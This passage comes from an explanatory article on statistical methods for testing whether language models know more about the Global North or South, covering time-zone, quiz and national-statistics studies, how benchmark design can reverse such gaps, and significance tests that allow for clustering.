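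Llama 3 70B was the most accurate of the eight models, with 56.1% correct on the first task and 33.4% on the harder one. (The paper's introduction gives 25.4% for the harder task, which conflicts with its results section.) The researchers found no advantage for Western countries, though they had expected one. Llama 3 70B did best when the second city was in Africa. It also did well on South America and the area around Russia, but significantly worse on North America and Oceania. Grouping the results by income or population showed no clear pattern.

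This is poor evidence of how accurately models can state facts about countries. When asked directly, Llama 3 70B gave the right time zone for 90% of the cities, so most of its errors on the harder task came from failing to use time zones it could state correctly. Putting the time zones in the prompt raised its accuracy on that task from 33.4% to 76.3%.

Daylight saving time may explain part of the regional pattern. The researchers examined 200 of the model's errors and traced about a quarter of them to mishandled clock changes. Most of the United States and Canada change their clocks, whereas Russia, most African countries and most of South America keep the same time all year. Questions about Africa may therefore have required less arithmetic.

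The researchers did find that accuracy depended on how familiar a place name was to the model. They couldn't count how often each name appeared in the training text, so they used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. They calculated it for "I live in" followed by each city and country, then sorted the cities into four equal groups, from very low perplexity (most familiar) to very high (least familiar).

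Llama 3 70B was right 53.9% of the time when both cities had low perplexity and 29.9% when both had very high perplexity. The paper reports a drop of 22.5 points, but the difference is 24.0. These percentages also start from the "low" group instead of the "very low" one, so the 22.5 may belong to a different comparison. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. Qwen2 72B's accuracy fell by 15.5 points between the most and least familiar groups.

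The choice of cities probably partly explains how a model can do better on familiar names and also do best on Africa. The cities come from a database that usually names each time zone after its largest city, and most countries contribute only one city. Nigeria is represented by Lagos, while the United States and Canada, which span many zones, also contribute small places such as Nome in Alaska and Atikokan in Ontario. A comparison of Lagos with Nome therefore reflects city size as much as region.

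### Quiz questions

Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 downloadable models in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, using 8,640 four-option questions in French from a public quiz website. They counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a model couldn't abstain. They used another language model to label each question with the continent most closely related to it.

The table gives the average for all 30 models, calculated from their published scores, and the results for the Italian model Velvet-14B and for Aya Expanse 32B, the most accurate of the 30 on Africa.

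| Continent | Questions | Average of 30 models | Velvet-14B | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 341 | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| North America | 1,955 | 57% | 62% | 76% |
| Asia | 690 | 56% | 63% | 75% |
| South America | 198 | 55% | 64% | 74% |
| Australia | 66 | 55% | 67% | 71% |
| Europe | 4,288 | 51% | 59% | 70% |

Velvet scored 7 points higher on Africa than on Europe, which is typical of the 30 models. Their average lead on Africa was 6.5 points, and 29 of them scored higher there. The exception was Minerva-7B, with 38% on Africa and 39% on Europe. For 16 models, the 95% intervals for the two continents don't overlap. But all 30 answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set of African questions would have raised nearly every model's Africa score.

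The reversal also depends on including Europe in the North. Africa's average lead over North America is only about one point, with 17 models scoring higher for Africa, eight scoring lower and five scoring the same. If the North were defined as the United States and Canada, these data would show practically no gap. Adding Europe would produce a small southern lead.

Mosolova and Seddah attribute the strong African results partly to the topics. The African questions include ancient Egypt and famous cities, while the European ones include French cheeses, Belgian beers and long-forgotten comedians. This is plausible because the website's contributors write for a French-speaking audience and presumably ask more obscure questions about subjects closer to home. Across all continents, the models also did better on history, averaging 69%, than on food, averaging 47%.

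However, the paper reports accuracy by category and by continent separately, not by continent within each category. Comparing accuracy on African and European questions about history alone would show how much of the difference comes from the mix of topics. Hung's June study also doesn't report the gap within a subject area.

The continent labels are another weakness. Two people checked 100 of them and found 92% correct. If 8% are wrong across the whole set, that is about 690 labels, twice the number of African questions. Quite a few of the questions labelled African could therefore be about somewhere else.

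### Lists of facts

The October 2026 study by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, which uses list questions, ranks South America near the top and Africa and Asia near the bottom, although South America and Africa are both largely in the Global South. A single score for the South would hide this difference and mostly reflect Africa and Asia, which together have about five times as many questions as South America.

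The continents are also represented very unevenly.

| Continent | Questions | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 653 | China, India, Indonesia, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (about 120 each) |
| Africa | 285 | Egypt and South Africa (120 each) |
| South America | 180 | Brazil (120) |

Two-thirds of the South American questions are about Brazil, so the continent's high ranking may largely reflect models' accuracy on one large country. The low-ranking Asian group includes Japan, which usually counts as part of the North.

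Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that the ranking reflects how well the training text covers each region. They caution that the results can't separate knowledge of a region from its coverage in English, because all the questions are in English and sources in local languages often document these regions better. Weaker coverage in English could help explain the low scores for Asia, but it doesn't easily explain the high scores for South America, where the main languages are Portuguese and Spanish.

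Even the low ranking for Africa is weak evidence about most of the continent, because Egypt and South Africa, two of its best-documented countries, account for 84% of the African questions. Kenya has five questions, Nigeria three and Chad none. A model could fail every African question outside Egypt and South Africa without changing the continent's score very much.

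## Why the direction of a gap can reverse

A test can show a southern lead even if the model knows more about the North. The southern answers may be easier to guess, or more of the southern questions may come from easy subjects. The reference data may leave out the southern countries that models know least about. The same question may also take less work to answer for a southern country. The published figures from Hung's June study, in which models did about 11 points better on the South on average, allow rough estimates of some of these effects. Abstentions can also reverse a gap, but the models in that study almost never abstained.

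### The tolerance band and small counts

The 10% band gives equal percentage errors the same mark whether a country's numbers are small or large, although Hung suggests that it favours countries with small numbers. A model that answers 40 when a poor country published 44 papers on AI is marked right, while a model that answers 12,000 when the United States published 15,000 is marked wrong. The marks differ because the first answer is 9% too low and the second is 20% too low.

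| Reference value | Model's answer | Error | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 40 | 9% | Right |
| 15,000 | 13,650 | 9% | Right |
| 44 | 35 | 20% | Wrong |
| 15,000 | 12,000 | 20% | Wrong |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | Wrong |

The band's width is proportional to the reference value, but for whole numbers it is strictest on small counts. A reference value of 15,000 allows 3,001 different answers, a value of 44 allows nine (40 to 48), and values from 1 to 9 allow only the exact answer. At zero the band has no width, and a scoring script that divides by the reference value will fail unless its author handles zeros separately.

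Small counts can still be easier to get right, because there are fewer plausible answers. If a country's count could be from 0 to 4, a random guess is right one time in five. If it could be from 1,000 to 20,000, a guess spread evenly on a logarithmic scale is within 10% of the true value only about 7% of the time. So small counts may well have helped the South, but probably because they are easy to guess, not because the band is more lenient.

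### Answers that are easy to guess

The clearest case is the number of AI laws each country has passed. Hung uses 2023 values for 124 countries from the AI Index, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) searched the legislation of 128 countries for the term "artificial intelligence". Only 32 countries had passed a law containing it between 2016 and 2023, and only 15 had done so in 2023. A model that answered "0" for every country would therefore be right for 75% of countries over the whole period and 88% in 2023.

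It is unclear which of the two counts Hung used. If the 124 countries are among Stanford's 128, at least 74% of the values for the whole period and at least 88% of the values for 2023 are zero.

The zeros are also unevenly spread. Stanford HAI lists 19 African countries among those it searched, and none of them passed an AI law in 2023. It also lists 44 European countries and territories, 11 of which passed one. A model that always answered "0" would score 100% on Africa and 75% on Europe, a 25-point lead for Africa that requires no knowledge of any country.

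Some of the zeros may be wrong, too. A few parliamentary databases allow searches only by title, so the researchers could have missed laws that mention AI only in the text. A model that correctly counted such a law would be marked wrong.

However, AI laws supply only 124 of the study's roughly 2,990 observations, or about 4%, so a 25-point lead on them adds only about one point to the overall lead. Guessing could explain much more of the overall lead only if it also helped with other statistics.

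A model may have scored well on some questions by guessing zero or a low number. In 2023, 32 of the 80 parliaments that Stanford HAI searched for mentions of AI had none, so a guess of "0" would be right for 40% of them. Counts of AI publications and patents matter more, because together they could supply up to 1,374 observations. Many poor countries probably had very few of either in 2010.

The results by year are weak evidence of this. Accuracy was highest for 2010, at 30.7%, even though the only statistics available for that year were publications, patents, citation impact and the two Safety statistics, which the models almost always got wrong. Models are unlikely to know more about AI patents from 2010 than about those from 2019, so the smaller numbers for 2010 may have been easier to guess.

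Guessable answers can also favour the North. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so always answering "100%" gives almost no error for Norway or Japan. The same answer has an absolute relative error of 0.5 for a country where half the population has electricity, and 0.9 for one where only a tenth does. Moayeri and colleagues included electricity access among the 11 statistics they tested, and at least one model had a mean error of just 5.8% on it. Errors were lower for countries with better access. Models would produce that pattern if they guessed "100%" or if they had learned less about poor countries.

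A researcher can test for this with a baseline that ignores the country:

1. For each statistic and year, find the single answer that scores best across all the countries in the test. To be strict, choose the answer for each country using only the other countries' values.
2. Give that answer for every country.
3. Score the answers by the same rule as the model's, and calculate the accuracy gap.
4. Compare the model with the baseline in each region.

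Suppose a model gets 85% of the European questions about AI laws right and 98% of the African ones, while the baseline gets 75% and 100%. The model scores 13 points higher on Africa than on Europe, but it beats the baseline by 10 points on Europe and falls 2 points short on Africa. These results are evidence of knowledge about Europe only. No model could beat the baseline on these African questions, so they can't provide evidence of knowledge about African AI laws.

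A stricter baseline gives each country the median value for its region or income group. Researchers can use it to detect a model that predicts high child mortality across the Sahel but can't give the rate for Chad. The random groupings that Moayeri and colleagues used test whether regions differ by more than chance, so they can't show whether the answers were easy to guess.

### A different mix of subjects

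A model can answer questions about the Global North more accurately than questions about the Global South in every subject and still be less accurate on the northern questions overall. This happens in the following invented test, where most northern questions are hard and most southern ones are easy.

| | North | South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy subject | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | +10 |
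| Hard subject | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | +5 |
| All questions | 26 of 100 (26%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | −39 |

This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, a name that *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) traces to a 1972 paper by the statistician Colin Blyth. It can arise when someone pools groups that differ in size and behaviour. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) gives several examples from online behaviour in which pooled data lead to wrong conclusions about individuals.

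Giving both regions the same mix of subjects removes the effect. If half the questions in each region were easy and half hard, the model would score 50% on the North and 42.5% on the South, a gap of +7.5 points. The gap of −39 points is therefore the sum of +7.5 points from differences within subjects and −46.5 points from the mix. The split depends on the mix chosen, but here any shared mix gives a positive gap because the model does better on the North in both subjects.

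Real subjects differ enough in difficulty for the mix of questions to affect scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 28% on questions about Nigeria in the main English part of *NaijaFacts* but 36% in the 54-country part, which adds easy questions on culture and politics.

The choice of questions could even put Nigeria ahead of Britain. Suppose a test had 80 questions on Nigerian culture and politics and 20 on Nigerian statistics. Claude would score about 82% if it got about 96% of the first group right (roughly the rate for Africa as a whole) and 28% of the second. The three strongest models in *NaijaFacts*, including Claude, scored between 66% and 79% on British and American questions, which were mostly statistical. If the test's British questions were all of that kind, Claude would score higher on Nigeria than on Britain, even though it answers statistical questions about Britain far more accurately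 than those about Nigeria.

The mix of subjects in a test also affects comparisons between models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test questions by subject and compared models in pairs. In 29.5% of the pairs, the model that did better on science did worse on art and sport. Either model in such a pair could score higher overall, depending on how many questions the test has on each subject.

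The models still do better on Africa than on Europe after the regression adjusts for theme, so a different mix of themes can't fully explain Hung's reversal. But the regression has only one term for each theme, and the statistics within a theme can differ in difficulty and in the countries they cover.

For example, the test can have up to ten observations on adoption for a European country: one for digital government, two for business skills, two for technology skills, and five for the share of firms analysing big data. The big-data figures cover only 34 countries, and an African country may have only three observations, one for digital government and two for business skills.

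Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of questions about big data and 50% of all other questions, wherever the country is. It will score 35% on Adoption for the European country and 50% for the African one. The regression would attribute this 15-point difference to region, because its term for Adoption treats all four statistics as equally difficult.

One can check for this by giving the regression a separate term for each of the 18 statistics instead of one for each theme. A simpler method is to compare North and South within each statistic and year, then average the differences using the same weights for both regions. Either method could use Hung's scored responses.

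### Which countries have a reference value

Hung's second explanation for the reversal is that the recorded values are spread unevenly across countries. The figures for computing power and model size come almost entirely from a few rich countries and China, and the tested models answered only 1.8% of the questions about them correctly. These questions lower the North's score, while most southern countries have no such questions.

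Accuracy averaged 21.4% on the North, 32.1% on the South and 27.4% overall, so about 43% of the observations, or 1,300, were northern. The two statistics on computing power and model size supply 114 observations. Even if all 114 were northern, leaving them out would raise the North's accuracy only to about 23%, closing about 2 points of the 11-point gap.

Security breaches may account for more, because those two statistics can supply up to 360 observations, nearly all from rich countries. Coverage of whole themes still can't be the full explanation, since the regression adjusts for theme.

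Coverage can also affect which southern countries appear in a test. Stanford HAI searched for AI laws in 19 of Africa's 54 countries. The search did not include Nigeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana or Chad, but it covered nearly all of Europe. Stanford HAI's search for mentions of AI in parliament included only 13 African countries. It tried to review every country's proceedings, but some countries had no publicly accessible database.

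A country whose parliament publishes searchable records may well have more text online on other subjects too. If so, models will know more about the countries in the test than about those left out. For example, a model might answer 40% of questions correctly about the 19 African countries covered, 15% about the other 35, and 30% about Europe.

| | Europe | Africa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
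| Countries with recorded values | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| All countries | 30% | 24% | +6 |

In this invented example, the missing countries alone cause the reversal. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, and the bias could also be in the opposite direction. International bodies sometimes collect figures because a country's own statistics are poor, and those figures may be hard for a model to recall.

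The record can also make an answer easier to guess. Stanford HAI lists the countries that have a national AI strategy and those that are developing one, but not those without one. If Hung's 35 values for national strategies came only from countries with a strategy, a model could score 100% by always answering "yes", even if it knew nothing about those countries.

Coverage also changes over time. The search for AI laws included 128 countries in the 2024 report and 116 areas in the following year's edition, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025). The next version, Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), covers only countries in the G20, a group of large economies. South Africa is the only African country among them. Repeating the test with the newest figures would therefore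 compare Europe with a very different set of Southern countries, without most of the zeros.

A researcher can check whether selective coverage inflates measured accuracy on the South by using a statistic that exists for nearly every country, such as the World Bank's index of digital government, which covers 198 countries. If models are more accurate on this index for the 19 African countries in the AI-law data than for the other 35, the statistics with poorer coverage probably overstate accuracy on Africa. If accuracy is about the same for both groups, selective coverage is a less likely explanation.

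A test can also be designed to exclude as few countries as possible. Moayeri and colleagues averaged three years of data for each country, mainly because a single year would have excluded more. The 54-country part of *NaijaFacts* keeps the mix of subjects and answer types fixed, and drops a question if the value is missing or ambiguous. Each country still has between 118 and 125 questions, so dropped questions can't have changed the scores very much. But no test can include questions about data that don't exist, such as national census results for a country that has never held a census.

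### The same question can be harder for one region

Two questions with the same wording can require different amounts of work. Llama 3 70B did best on African cities in the time-zone test in *Around the World in 24 Hours*. The test's questions about North American cities probably require more work, because clock changes are common in North America but rare in Africa.

Suppose a model uses the correct standard time for Lagos, Nairobi and New York but doesn't adjust for clock changes. Lagos is one hour ahead of universal time (UTC) and Nairobi three hours ahead all year, so the model can always convert between them correctly. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter, but its clocks were an hour ahead of standard time for 238 days in 2023, from 12 March to 5 November. The test drew its dates at random from that year, so the model would get about 65% of conversions between Lagos and New York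 wrong.

Time questions about the United States and Canada are also harder because each country has several time zones. A model can work out the time in Lagos from the fact that Lagos is in Nigeria, but for Atikokan, Ontario, it needs information about the town itself.

This explanation for the African lead is an inference, because the researchers didn't report how the errors involving clock changes were distributed between regions. Clock changes are unlikely to explain the lead fully, since 48.2% of the errors they examined came from using the wrong time zone for at least one city.

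The explanation does make predictions that are easy to test:

- Llama should do better on Phoenix, which keeps the same time all year, than on Denver, which is in the same time zone but changes its clocks.
- It should do worse on Cairo than on Lagos, because Egypt brought back summer time in 2023.
- Africa's lead over North America should shrink if all the dates are in January, when New York is on standard time.

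Legal questions have a similar problem. A question about the notice period for ending a tenancy is harder to answer, or has no single right answer, in a country like Australia, where each state has its own tenancy law.

Asking the same questions about each country, as *NaijaFacts* does, helps quite a lot. But the answer to a matched question, such as what share of people have clean water, can still be easier to guess for one country than for another, so the baseline is still needed.

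Differences in difficulty matter less to someone who only wants to know how often a model will be right. A person scheduling calls would get more correct answers about Lagos than about New York, whatever the reason. This would not show that the model knows more about Nigeria, or that it will do better on Nigerian mortality rates.

### When to believe a reversal

A southern lead is credible if it is larger than the baseline's lead, appears when the questions are matched, and persists under a second scoring rule. For national statistics, matching means comparing the same statistic for the same year and checking that countries with missing values don't differ much from the rest. If the comparison includes only a few countries, the lead must also be too large to be explained by chance.

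The second scoring rule matters because the same answers can score very differently under two reasonable rules. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested ten models with yes-or-no questions on vocabulary. All ten beat the 50% baseline for accuracy, but only six beat the baseline for the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases that it finds.

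A researcher looking only at accuracy could easily conclude that a model does about equally well everywhere when it is almost always answering "no". For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes", it was right 86.4% of the time, but it found only 1.5% of the cases where "yes" was right. If half the correct answers were "yes", its accuracy would be about 51% and its F1 score about 0.03. Its score by country, evidently F1, was zero for 15 of the 21 countries.

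For Hung's data, one could repeat the scoring with bands of 5% and 25%, and separately allow an error of one for counts below ten. If the South led under all of these rules, the choice of band would no longer plausibly explain its lead. Absolute relative error is less suitable for counts with many zeros, because when the true value is 0, it gives an answer of 1 the same worst possible score as an answer of 1,000.

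No reversal found so far has passed all three checks. Hung used one band and no country-blind baseline, and didn't match the comparison by statistic. The time-zone questions match in wording but probably not in difficulty. In the French quiz that Mosolova and Seddah used, a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct for every continent, but the questions aren't matched.

The same checks should apply to a northern lead. *NaijaFacts* does fairly well on them, because its questions are matched and easily guessed answers could explain less than a third of its 30-point gap. But it marks answers only as right or wrong. Scoring the numerical answers by how far off they are would show whether the models' wrong answers are close to Nigeria's true figures.

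## Testing a gap within one subject area

Suppose a model correctly answers 16 of 20 health questions about the Global North and 11 of 20 about the Global South. Its accuracy is 80% on the North and 55% on the South, so the accuracy gap is +25 percentage points. The odds ratio is (16/4) / (11/9), or about 3.3.

A significance test assumes that the true gap is zero and calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The test should be two-sided, meaning that it counts large gaps in either direction, because published studies have found both.

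The same 27 right answers give p-values from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the test and on how many countries the 40 questions cover.

### What counts as one observation

Most simple tests assume that answers are independent, so that knowing whether one is right tells you nothing about the others. Tests of language models often break this assumption:

- **Repeated wordings.** Three wordings of a question about child mortality in Chad test the same piece of knowledge three times. Average them into one score, or choose one wording in advance.
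- **Several models.** Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. Test the gap separately for each model.
- **Many questions per country.** A model that has learned little about Chad will probably miss several of its health statistics. Record the country with every answer and use a test that allows for clustering.

Counting repeated answers to a question as separate observations leaves the estimated gap about the same but makes it look more precise. It shrinks the standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by a factor of up to the square root of the number of repeats. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore counts a question, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit.

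The design effect measures how much information clustering removes:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of responses per country and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation that lies between countries. If ρ is 0, responses about the same country are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they are all right or all wrong together.

If a test has 400 responses, 20 for each of 20 countries, and responses within each country have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 400 responses then give about as much information as 400/4.8 = 83 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect, so here they should be about 2.2 times as wide as they would be for 400 independent responses.

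In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent 120 prompts to four models five times each, to see whether they would recommend a particular estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker. Because the 20 responses to each prompt had a correlation of 0.258, the 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Allowing for clustering also changed one of the study's conclusions. On nine pairs of translated prompts, the models named someone in 36.7% of responses to the English versions and 15.6% of those to the local-language versions. Treating the 360 responses as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000005, but the p-value was 0.074 after allowing for clustering.

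Hung's June study has 35,880 responses but only about 2,990 reference values, because four models each answered three wordings of every question. If the 12 responses for each value were as correlated as Żatuchin's, the full set would carry about as much information as 9,300 independent responses. That number would fall to about 5,500 at a correlation of 0.5 and 2,990 at a correlation of 1.

Even the 2,990 values aren't independent. Many are the same statistic for the same country in different years, and a model that correctly answers how many AI papers Kenya published in 2016 may well get the 2019 figure right too. A z-test that treated all 35,880 responses as independent would put the overall southern lead of 11 points more than 20 standard errors from zero. Hung's regression, which allows for differences between countries, puts the difference between Africa and Europe about four standard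 errors from zero. These comparisons cover different countries, so they show only roughly how much a test that assumes independence can overstate the evidence for a gap.

Asking the same question more than once helps a little, because it averages out the randomness in a model's replies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, but even unlimited repeats can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, so only adding more questions can reduce it.

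Answers can also cluster by source. *NaijaFacts* warns that a model that memorised one table could answer many of its questions, since most of the Nigerian answers come from one survey report and 26 American ones from another. If a subject area relies on a few publications, it helps to report the number of publications as well as the number of questions.

### Tests when each country supplies one answer

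Suppose first that each of the 40 questions asks for child mortality in a different country. Clustering within countries then isn't a problem, because there is only one question per country.

**The two-proportion z-test** divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (pN − pS) / √[p(1 − p)(1/nN + 1/nS)]

Here pN and pS are the two accuracies, nN and nS are the numbers of questions, and p is the accuracy over all questions, 27/40 = 67.5%. The standard error is 14.8 points, so z = 25/14.8 = 1.69. The two-sided p-value is 0.091.

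This test assumes independent answers and a sample large enough for the gap to follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against such methods when there are fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations of a single model's accuracy on 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal curve contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. There are only about 200 countries, so a test with one answer per country is rarely large enough. The z-test is better suited to large sets of separate news claims or companies.

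**Fisher's exact test** doesn't need a large sample. It takes the total of 27 right answers as fixed and asks how often chance would divide them this unevenly. Imagine 40 cards, 27 of them marked "right". Shuffle them and deal 20 to the North. The probability that the North receives exactly k right answers is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(20, 27 − k) / C(40, 27)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 16, this is 4,845 × 167,960 / 12,033,222,880 = 0.0676. The calculation adds the probabilities of all the outcomes at least as favourable to the North.

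| Right on North | Right on South | Gap in points | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 | +25 | 0.06763 |
| 17 | 10 | +35 | 0.01750 |
| 18 | 9 | +45 | 0.00265 |
| 19 | 8 | +55 | 0.00021 |
| 20 | 7 | +65 | 0.00001 |
| Total | | | 0.08800 |

The groups are the same size, so equally large southern leads have the same total probability, and the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.088 = 0.176.

Fisher's p-value is nearly twice the z-test's because the gap can take only certain values. With 27 right answers in total, it can be 15, 25 or 35 points, but nothing in between. The z-test uses a smooth curve and counts only the area beyond 25 points. Fisher's test counts the whole probability of a 25-point gap, which spans 20 to 30 points on the curve. Starting the z-test at 20 points instead of 25 gives a p-value of 0.177, almost the same as Fisher's.

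Fisher's test is conservative. In this example, a northern lead would be significant only if the split were 17–10 or wider, and splits that wide in either direction occur by chance 4.1% of the time, less than the 5% that the threshold allows. Bowyer and colleagues also find the test too conservative in small samples. But the choice between the two tests doesn't matter much here, because neither gives a significant result.

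**An interval** is more informative than either p-value because it shows which gaps are compatible with the data. The usual normal-curve interval runs from −3 to +53 points. A better choice for small samples is Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as an improvement that standard software libraries often lack. It starts with a Wilson interval for each region's accuracy:

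[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives 58.4% to 91.9% for the North and 34.2% to 74.2% for the South. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of these intervals, the limits for the gap are

lower limit = gap − √[(pN − lN)² + (uS − pS)²]

upper limit = gap + √[(uN − pN)² + (pS − lS)²]

The result is −4 to +49 points. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives almost the same interval. It treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely beforehand, then updates on the answers:

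1. Draw a few thousand random values for northern accuracy from a Beta(17, 5) distribution. The two numbers are the right and wrong answers, each plus one.
2. Draw the same number for southern accuracy from a Beta(12, 10) distribution.
3. Subtract each southern value from a northern one, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

About 95% of the differences are positive, so this method puts the probability of a northern lead at about 95%. This is roughly consistent with the two-sided p-value of 0.09, because the 95% covers only one direction.

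### Matching the questions

It is usually best to ask for the same statistics, for the same year, about every country. Moayeri and colleagues asked for the same statistics about nearly every country, but their standard question didn't specify a year. Suppose the 40 questions cover four health statistics for ten countries. In the invented results below, 1 means right and 0 means wrong.

| Country | Life expectancy | Child mortality | Measles vaccination | Maternal mortality | Total right |
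|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Portugal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Brazil | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Kenya | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Laos | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first five countries are northern and the other five southern, so the totals are still 16 and 11. The gaps for the four statistics are 0, +40, +20 and +40 points, which average +25.

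Matching removes differences in the difficulty of the statistics. Suppose the researcher had asked only about life expectancy in the North and only about maternal mortality in the South. The model would have scored 100% for the North and 20% for the South, a gap of +80 points. Swapping the two statistics would have given 60% and 100%, a gap of −40 points. The researcher could learn little from either gap about the model's knowledge of the two regions.

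Matching also makes the estimate more precise. A hard statistic lowers both regions' scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of its effect. Miller recommends comparing two models on the same questions for a similar reason.

Even with matching, official figures may be less reliable for some countries, and the country-blind baseline is still needed to check for answers that are easy to guess. In the table, the life expectancy answer is correct for every country, probably because a 10% band makes that statistic easy to guess. Matching also doesn't address clustering, since each country still supplies four related answers.

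Exact matching isn't always possible. The 54-country part of *NaijaFacts* matches only the mix of subjects and answer types, but it takes each statistic from a single source for all countries, because different sources often disagree.

### Four questions per country

The z-test and Fisher's test would give the same p-values for these ten countries as for 40, because neither uses the country labels. A researcher who has the labels can estimate the correlation between answers about the same country:

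ρ = (B − W) / [B + (m − 1)W]

B is m times the average variance of the countries' accuracies within a region, and W is the average variance of the answers within a country. Calculating B separately for each region keeps the North–South gap from counting as clustering. Here B = 0.3625, W = 0.175 and m = 4, so ρ is 0.21. The design effect is 1.63, so the 40 answers give about as much information as 24 independent ones. Widening the standard error to account for this raises the z-test's p-value from 0.091 to 0.19.

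A researcher would therefore learn more about the gap in that statistic by asking one question about each of 40 countries than about the gap in health by asking four questions about each of ten. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) uses 100 maths problems to show that clustering makes scores vary more. The standard deviation of scores across samples was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

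Ten countries are far too few to estimate ρ reliably, but Qiu found that results from earlier systems can help. For a coding test, results from ten earlier systems predicted the effect of clustering for a typical new system to within about 3%, as long as the test used at least two code repositories. A researcher studying countries could similarly estimate ρ from other models' answers to the same questions.

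Qiu also warns that a high ρ can come from the mix of questions. Grouping maths problems by subject and difficulty gave a ρ of 0.40, but the effect disappeared when every sample had the same mix. Matched questions avoid this because they cover the same statistics for every country.

#### Country averages

The simplest analysis treats each country's accuracy as one observation, so there are five for each region. The standard error of the gap is then

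√(s²N/5 + s²S/5)

where s²N and s²S are the variances of the five country accuracies in each region. This gives 19.0 points. A t-test, which allows for the small number of countries, gives a p-value of 0.23 and a 95% interval of −19 to +69 points. It assumes that countries are independent and that their accuracies roughly follow a normal curve.

Researchers often use clustered standard errors instead. Miller's formula adds up how strongly answers in the same cluster vary together. On published benchmarks, it gave standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large as those that ignored clustering. In the ten-country example, the standard error is 17.0 points, compared with 14.3 from the equivalent formula for independent answers. This is still too low, because with five countries per region the formula underestimates the variation between countries.

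According to *GYROval* (2026), a common rule is to have at least about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time give them 8–12% of the time.

Resampling doesn't solve the problem of having few countries. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single answers, which is the right approach when there are many clusters. But Qiu found that nominal 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% of the time with two code repositories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also advises against resampled intervals with fewer than 100 observations.

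#### The Mann–Whitney test

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the country accuracies. It compares each northern country with each southern one and gives the North one point if the northern country's accuracy is higher, or half a point for a tie. The North gets 18.5 points from 25 comparisons, and the exact p-value is 0.24.

The test assumes that countries are independent, but not that their values follow a normal curve. It suits measures with extreme values, such as the average relative error for each country, because one huge error can't dominate the result. It doesn't estimate the gap in percentage points. With only four questions per country, many countries will tie, so an exact version of the test is safer than the usual approximation.

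The Kruskal–Wallis test extends the idea to more than two groups. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) used it to compare seven models' scores on texts from nine world regions. Six models showed significant differences between regions, and four of them did worse on texts from North America. The task was labelling texts, so the results aren't evidence about factual recall.

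#### A permutation test on whole countries

A permutation test asks how often a random division of the same countries would produce a gap this large:

1. Calculate each country's accuracy and the observed gap.
2. Shuffle the labels "North" and "South" between countries, keeping all four answers from each country together.
3. Calculate the gap again.
4. Repeat for every possible division, or for about 10,000 random ones if there are too many.
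5. Find the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one in either direction. This is the p-value.

There are 252 ways to divide ten countries into two groups of five. The group labelled "North" leads by at least 25 points in 38 of them, and the group labelled "South" does in another 38, so the p-value is 76/252 = 0.30.

This p-value is higher than the others partly because many divisions give a gap of exactly 25 points, and the test counts all of them. The test assumes that, if region made no difference, any country could equally well have had either label. That isn't quite true if neighbouring countries tend to have similar accuracies, because there are then fewer independent countries than there appear to be.

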